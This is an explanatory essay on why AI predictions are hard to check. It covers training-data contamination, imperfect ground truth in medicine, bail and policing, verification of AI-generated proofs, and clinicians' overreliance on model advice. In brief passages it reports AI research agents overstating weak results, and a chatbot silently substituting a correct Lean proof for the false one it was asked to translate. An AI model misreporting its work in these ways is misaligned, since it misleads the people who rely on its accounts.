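A developer who adapts a foundation model can test whether it relies on a particular cue by adding the cue to test images, as Salman and colleagues did with the chain-link pattern, and comparing the results with those of a model trained from scratch. She can't test for a cue that hasn't occurred to her, and she often can't look through the pretraining data for ideas because many pretraining datasets are proprietary.

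She may not even know whether her test images were part of them. DinoBloom's makers listed a dataset called "LabAnonymous" among their training data. Sharma and Tapadiva identified it as MLL23, the public dataset on which DinoBloom-L came tenth. Both consist of the same 41,906 images from a laboratory in Munich, and the published description of MLL23 lists DinoBloom as an earlier user. The other two test datasets were also in DinoBloom's pretraining data.

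It is unclear how much this exposure affected DinoBloom's scores. When Sharma and Tapadiva trained heads on the other datasets instead, DinoBloom did best on the one dataset absent from its pretraining data, the opposite of what one would expect if exposure inflated its scores. But that dataset may be easier, and four datasets are too few to tell. The researchers found no record that networks pretrained on web images, such as CLIP, had been exposed to these blood cells, but they could not rule it out.

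OpenAI got language models to reproduce the solutions to its programming problems, which showed that the problems had been in the models' training data. A developer using a frozen image network has no equally simple check, because the network returns only a list of numbers. She can instead test on images her hospital took after the foundation model was released, since those cannot have been in its pretraining data.

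## Why predictions are hard to check against the truth in medicine, policy and science

A hospital can collect images that no foundation model was trained on, but somebody still has to supply the correct answer for each one. Every test described so far depends on these answers, which researchers call ground truth. For many important predictions, the only ground truth is another person's opinion or a substitute already on record, and sometimes nobody will ever learn the answer. Even a careful judge with full access to the model and its data can't make up for missing or imperfect ground truth by examining them more closely.

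### When the right answer is an expert's opinion

To diagnose breast disease, a pathologist examines a slide of tissue under a microscope. Usually no further test settles what the slide shows, so developers train and test their models on pathologists' diagnoses. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measured how well pathologists agree. Three specialists diagnosed 240 cases separately, then discussed those they disagreed on to reach a reference diagnosis for each. Another 115 pathologists then diagnosed 60 cases each.

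| Reference diagnosis | Diagnoses that matched it |
|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| All cases | 75% |

The pathologists recognised invasive cancer reliably but matched the reference on atypia less than half the time. Elmore and colleagues had deliberately included many difficult cases, and they later estimated that about 92% of diagnoses would match the reference given the mix of cases seen in ordinary practice. Even the three specialists who set the reference were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

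An imperfect reference distorts a model's test score. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the reference is right for a share *r* of cases, and the model is right for a share *a*, with mistakes unrelated to those in the reference. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

If the reference panel labels 90% of slides correctly, a perfect model scores 90% against the panel's labels, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A model that has learned to copy the panel, including its mistakes, scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time. The copy therefore ranks above the perfect model, and testing on more slides labelled by the same panel would not change that.

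Later events can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was right, but they may take years, and treatment can change them. If a surgeon removes suspicious tissue and the patient stays healthy, the operation may have saved her or she may never have needed it. The same problem produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received more intensive care. A randomised trial could estimate the average outcome without treatment, but doctors cannot ethically withhold a treatment they know to work.

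### Health cost in place of health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that a large hospital used to choose patients for such a programme. Patients' records don't include a number for their need for care, so the model predicted their medical costs instead. The researchers compared its scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

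The model was trained to predict patients' costs, and Black and White patients with the same score did go on to have similar costs. The model did not use race as an input. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

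The explanation is that care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors. They estimated that if the hospital had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of patients automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

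A held-out test would have shown little wrong, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. The researchers could see the problem only because they had a separate measure of health. They also trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

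The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer diagnoses. The researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which showed the same pattern. These measurements exist only for patients who were tested, so they don't fully solve the problem, but they make it unlikely that doctors' habits of diagnosis explain the gap.

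### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A judge deciding bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Suppose that of 1,000 defendants, judges release 600, and 120 of those reoffend before trial. Nobody can observe what the other 400 would have done. If all 1,000 had been released, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 12% (120 of 1,000), if none of the 400 would have reoffended, to 52% (520 of 1,000), if all of them would have.

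More generally, if judges release a share $q$ of defendants and a share $m$ of those reoffend, the reoffending rate if everyone were released would lie between $qm$ and $qm + (1-q)$. The width of this range is the share of defendants kept in jail, so data on more defendants would not narrow it.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017. Judges presumably chose whom to detain for reasons that may not be in the data, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. The detained defendants might therefore have behaved differently from the released ones, and the 20% rate we get by assuming they would have behaved the same may be wrong. The same problem affects medicine when doctors take biopsies only from patients whom a model flags, because the cancers it missed aren't counted.

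Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to work around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used 554,689 cases from New York City, in which judges had released about 74% of defendants. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so that was the main outcome their model predicted.

One of their findings doesn't depend on guessing what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. So the judges were releasing many people whose records already suggested a high risk.

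Their best-known estimates are that judges who followed the model's ranking could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. Such a policy would release some people whom judges had detained, and whose outcomes if released were therefore unknown. The researchers at first assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records.

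To rely less on this assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. For example, if two judges each hear 1,000 comparable cases, the lenient judge might release 800 defendants and the strict judge 600. The model then picks the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 800 to detain. This leaves 600 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released, whose outcomes are all known. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 600, the model chose the additional detentions better than the strict judge did, which is what the researchers found.

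The comparison requires that the judges hear similar cases, which is plausible because the courts assigned cases roughly at random within a given courthouse and shift. It also keeps the lenient judge's own 200 detentions, so the result is evidence about the model alone only if lenient and strict judges are equally good at noticing risks absent from the records. The method can't test a policy of releasing people whom even the most lenient judges detain, because their outcomes are missing.

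Judges may also have aims that the label leaves out, such as preventing violence. The researchers found that the model could reduce several kinds of crime at once, including violent crime, so these other aims probably don't explain all of its advantage over the judges. All of these results come from simulations, so they don't show what would happen if judges saw the model's scores and could overrule them.

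### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when every outcome is on record, the prediction may have influenced it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a hospital gives a ward more preventive care when a model predicts more infections there, so that a predicted rate *p* leads to an actual rate of

$$0.4 - 0.6\,p$$

Without extra care, 40% of patients would get an infection. A model that correctly predicts this leads the hospital to give so much extra care that the rate drops to 16%, and a tester would conclude that the model had been badly wrong. If developers retrained it on the new data, it would predict 16%. The hospital would then cut back on care, and infections would rise to about 30%.

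If the developers keep retraining the model, its prediction settles at 25%, which matches the outcome exactly. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. It passes every test on current data, but a manager who mistook it for the risk without extra care, and cancelled that care to save money, would be unprepared when the rate rose to 40%.

In policing, predictions can change crime records without changing the amount of crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this with a model. In a simple version, two districts have identical crime rates and one recorded crime each. Every day the police patrol one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the recorded crimes, and record one crime there. After the first patrol, that district has two of the three recorded crimes, so it is twice as likely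 as the other to be patrolled next.

Each district's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two equally safe districts could therefore end up with 10% and 90% of recorded crime by chance alone. A model trained on these records would predict next year's records well. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues also propose giving less weight to crimes that police find in districts they were already likely to patrol.

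Another way to break such a loop is to ignore the prediction for a small random group of cases and see what happens. This gives a fair comparison, but it means leaving some patients without extra care or sending some patrols to places where the police expect no crime. Officials may find that hard to defend, especially if the prediction turns out to be right.

### New mathematics has no answer key

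On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. An open problem has no known answer to compare with the model's, so someone has to check the proof itself. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but a mathematician may need weeks to read one long proof.

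Software can do part of the checking. People or AI systems can write out a proof in full detail in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of results had a complete Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written arguments.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also corrected 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the faults, which would mean the company was still auditing the papers after releasing them.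 But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full or partial solutions to roughly 9% of them. That percentage measures how often the model produced something OpenAI thought worth releasing, not how often those results are correct.

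Even specialists have struggled to understand the papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems, and would have rejected it outright as a journal editor. The release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody had verified the proof by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the result simplifies, said he did not know whether anyone understood it.

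AI systems can help with the reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed a repaired AI-assisted proof three times and found no errors, but OSVerify then found one that invalidated it. Repeated reviews that find no errors are weak evidence that a proof is correct if the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

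### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A Lean proof leaves little doubt that its steps are valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers statements from 50 papers, which people translated by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the audits found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

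This check takes much less work than reading the whole proof. One result in OpenAI's release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. The written paper has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can inspect it quickly. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts that Kallel and El Louadi make the same point about another set of AI-written results, where people had to audit only a small fraction of the text that the computer had checked.

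A short statement can still be controversial. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Five physicists checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and accepted it in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. His objection concerns what the theorem means, so running Lean again can't resolve it.

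The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The claim is that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

This is true, because the left side equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$ and neither factor is negative. The researchers gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at $x=0$ it gives −1 instead of 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors instead of translating the false one. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the chatbot's proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

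They found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere, the formal proof establishes a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate step from the paper, because they can be confident of the final theorem but still have to check that step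 themselves.

### Research that no program can check

Most scientific claims can't be checked automatically, the way Lean checks a proof. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for people who could reliably judge research done by AI agents. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

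They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had tested their hypotheses on hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings, although the tests were too small to support them. AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms during the work. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

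The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but consider the papers unambiguously poor. Two papers are also a small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the choice of model or software caused the failures.

They chose the original authors because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Half of the disagreements, or 12.5% of all papers, are then papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected, so the second committee rejects half of what the first accepted. Committees that accepted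 a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the accepted ones. Grading by the original authors avoids this, but it takes an expert days per paper and works only for questions that someone has already spent months answering.

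### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry that scientists will stop noticing when the answer they need to check a prediction is missing or doubtful. Their paper *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) starts from experiments in which people overrated their ability to explain everyday objects such as zips, then lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation. People also tend to mistake other people's knowledge for their own.

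Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools can encourage this mistake in scientists. A researcher whose model predicts a phenomenon well may believe she understands it. She may also think she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is exploring only those her tools can test. Or she may treat the tools as objective, although their data and design reflect particular people's choices. If a whole field adopts the same tools, it could publish more while understanding less, and fewer researchers would be using other methods that might expose the errors.

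Messeri and Crockett based their warning on related research and did not measure whether scientists who use AI understand less. Some philosophers had already given reasons to doubt that opaque models cause the problem. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a scientist can learn from a model without knowing how it works, provided that other evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. On her view, a skin-cancer classifier can add to our understanding because doctors already know a good deal about how a lesion's appearance relates to disease. Eamon Duede added in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that opacity does little harm when a model only suggests an idea that scientists then test by other means.

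This reply works well for the zeta-function theorem, since Lean's check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. It helps less with the Hodge proof, as long as nobody has verified it. It doesn't help with the Obermeyer case, where the hospital's only routine check was against the wrong quantity. Checking a result is also different from understanding it. According to 72news.ru, the mathematician Ana Caraiani told the Financial Times that people in her field need to know why something is true as well as that it is true.

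### How little one person's experience reveals

People who can't check a model against the truth may judge it by their own experience instead. A doctor who has used a model for a hundred patients without noticing a mistake will feel reassured.

Suppose the model is always right except in a subgroup that makes up 2% of patients, where it is wrong half the time. The chance of an error on a random patient is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, and the chance of seeing no error in 100 patients is

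$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

More than a third of doctors would therefore see no errors from a model that is no better than a coin toss for one group of patients. A doctor would need to use the model on about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

A single error doesn't reveal a pattern either. Only 26% of doctors would see two or more errors among their first 100 patients, and those doctors would still have to notice what the affected patients had in common. The calculation also assumes that doctors learn of every error. If they learn of only half, because the correct answer arrives late or never, the chance of seeing no errors among the first 100 patients rises to 61%.

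If fifty doctors pooled their cases, they would have 5,000 patients, about 100 of them in the subgroup, and could expect about 50 errors. That is enough for a hospital to find a weakness that hardly any of the doctors could find alone, but only if it learns the correct answers, records the errors and compares the patients.

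## How people decide whether to rely on a model's advice

A hospital may learn how often a model is wrong by pooling its doctors' cases, but each doctor still has to decide whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Following a model's wrong advice is called overreliance, or automation bias, and rejecting its correct advice is called underreliance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these mistakes. They call reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. A doctor may distrust a model but follow it anyway because she has no time to check. Another may trust a model mainly because it tends to agree with her.

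### When a second look lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. A doctor reviews every answer. She corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also overturns 90 of the 900 right answers. Together they are right about 900 − 90 + 50 = 860 patients, 40 fewer than the model alone. A doctor who accepted every answer would have overrelied on the model 100 times, once for each error, but would have been right about 900 patients.

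More generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects and *o* the share of its right answers that the user overturns. The accuracy of the pair is

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)\,c$$

and this is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{c}{o} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The doctor in the example was only five times as likely. If the model is right 60% of the time, any ratio above 1.5 is enough, and the same doctor would raise the accuracy to 74%. So a doctor whose judgement stays the same can make the final answers more accurate with a poor model, then less accurate than the model's own once a better one replaces it.

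This calculation gives every error the same weight. If the 50 errors she corrected were missed cancers and the 90 she introduced each led only to an extra scan, a hospital might reasonably prefer the pair.

Agreement with a model doesn't prove reliance, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the model might have made that mistake without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers therefore asked people for their own answer first, showed them the advice and let them change their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right rejected wrong advice. Answering first may itself change people's behaviour, since they have already thought about the case when they see the advice. Most of these experiments also used laypeople, so they provide little evidence about how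 doctors behave.

### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified subtle errors that trained doctors could still identify.

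In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
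|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw difference is one average minus the other. The adjusted difference is an estimate of what the gap would be if the groups were alike in the respects the statistical model takes into account. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily make one group somewhat stronger. An adjustment widens the gap if the doctors given flawed advice started with some advantage, such as more experience.

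Both figures probably understate how much a flawed recommendation lowers the score of a doctor who reads it. Only half of the recommendations in the second group were flawed, so if the sound ones helped both groups equally, the raw drop on the flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so its errors can't have misled the rest.

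Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect, so the trial doesn't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. Researchers could settle this by giving a third group the same errors in the same words, but attributing them to a senior colleague or a reference book. If that group's scores fell just as far, the problem would be bad information in general. The distinction might not matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, since the tool would introduce the errors either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because training doctors about language models makes less sense if a wrong textbook would mislead them just as easily.

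The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the gap may reflect help to the first group rather than harm to the second. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, but planted no errors. They randomised 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Yet according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access evidently got little benefit from a tool that could have helped them a lot. They may have rejected good answers or asked the model worse questions than the researchers did.

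Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Here too, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without advice.

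### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more careful. In the trial, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the recommendations every doctor received contained significant errors. To set their expectations, doctors in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. They also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers derived both by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

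Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the effect could be anything from trivial to substantial. Because the treatment group received both kinds of information together, the result doesn't show which one helped. It also doesn't show how much of the damage from errors in the advice the warnings undid, since no group had error-free advice. The paper is a preprint from June 2026, and the data are not yet public.

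The researchers had also planted the errors themselves. Three other models may readily detect a mistake inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The traffic light would then show the doctor green for a wrong answer.

Another difficulty is that half of the flawed group's advice in both trials was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. The doctor in the earlier example rejects half of all wrong answers and a tenth of all right ones. If the model is right in 500 of 1,000 cases, she raises the number of correct answers to 700, but if it is right in 900, she lowers the number to 860. A warning that only makes doctors more sceptical could therefore raise their scores in a trial like this one and lower them in a hospital, where the model would be right more often. A trial with a realistic share of errors would need many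 more cases, which is presumably why researchers rarely run one.

### Do people and models do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

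On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks, two of which show the contrast. Cabrera and colleagues had studied all three using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

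| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the formula above, people using a model that is right 73% of the time are more accurate than the model alone if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. People exceeded this ratio with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion, which fits these figures.

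The baseline puts the teams at a slight disadvantage. Whichever of two competitors scores higher in an experiment has probably also been somewhat lucky, especially if they are close in ability, and the team has to beat that lucky score. This could explain a small average deficit, but it is unlikely to explain the deficit of half a standard deviation in the experiments where AI was better.

Newer studies of generative AI show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But only 171 of the comparisons also included results for the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only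 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The earlier analysis covered almost entirely different papers and found a similar pattern, so the agents' mistakes are less likely to have produced the result.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these averages understate what people can do. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. In 64 of the papers, participants never found out whether their answers were right, so they had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

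When participants got this feedback, teams did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). The difference was uncertain, and it appeared mainly in experiments that also showed people an explanation of the AI's answers. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. Even if feedback works, somebody has to know the right answer soon after the decision, and in medicine and criminal justice often nobody does.

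### When people reject good advice

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists in a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to a more specific form of underreliance, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

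It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model after seeing it make an error. Suppose a doctor thinks a model is equally likely to be 95% or 80% accurate, so she expects it to be right 87.5% of the time. An error is four times as likely from the worse model, so after seeing one she should think there is an 80% chance that she has the worse model, and lower her estimate of its accuracy to 83%. About eight right answers in a row would bring her estimate back to 87.5%. If she is right 75% of the time without help, then even after the error she should prefer the model's answer to her own when she has nothing else to go on. Algorithm aversion is a mistake if she rejects the model for being imperfect without considering whether she is more accurate herself.

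Overreliance and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person. A doctor may follow a model's advice while its errors are too subtle for her to notice, then stop using it after she sees an obvious one, even though the model performs better than she does.

### The cues people use

People who can't check a language model's answer directly have to judge it by other cues, such as how well it reads. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that these models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. A human colleague will often hesitate when unsure, so fluency is some evidence that she knows the answer, but it is much weaker evidence for a model that writes smoothly whether or not it is right.

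Fluency may contribute to overreliance, but how much is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. Overreliance can also occur without fluent prose. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw only a suggested category, and many still followed it.

Some models attach a probability to each answer. The probability is a better cue if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But calibration can fail when the data change, as it did when Sharma and Tapadiva tested their models on blood-cell images from other laboratories. A doctor who relied on the stated confidence would be badly misled where the model was unreliable. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well the teams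 did.

Past experience with a model helps people judge whether its advice is correct only as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began. Their experience was accurate, but it did not apply to the next 40 mammograms. The same can happen to a doctor after a software update or a move to another hospital.

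People also trust a model more when it agrees with them. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for about 80% of patients and a model does so for about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 74% of patients, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right 69% of the time. In this case, agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right, and in a disagreement the doctor should usually defer to the model unless she has information the model lacks.

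Those figures hold only if the doctor's errors and the model's are unrelated. If both miss the same faint tumours, perhaps because the model learned from the diagnoses of doctors like her, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Agarwal's radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information.

### Losing the skill to check

A doctor can correct a model's errors only if she can do the task herself, and she may get worse at it if she stops practising. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors' hospitals had introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those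 they performed without it afterwards.

If the doctors had become less skilled, that would be serious, because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The results could also reflect a habit of paying less attention rather than a lost skill, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the AI.

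The effect may be different for people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. A tool that points out adenomas could plausibly teach beginners what to look for, while experts already know and have more skill to lose by leaving the search to the machine. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so a difference in talent between two or three of them could have produced the result.

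## Whether explanations of a black box reveal its errors

A doctor who can't tell whether a model's advice is right may want to see the reason for it. If a network rated a pneumonia patient as low-risk because she had asthma, a doctor who saw that reason would know to ignore the rating. Researchers developed post-hoc explanation methods to supply such reasons for black boxes. An explanation can expose an error only if it is close enough to what the model computes, a property called fidelity, and the person who sees it recognises the error.

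### Local surrogate models

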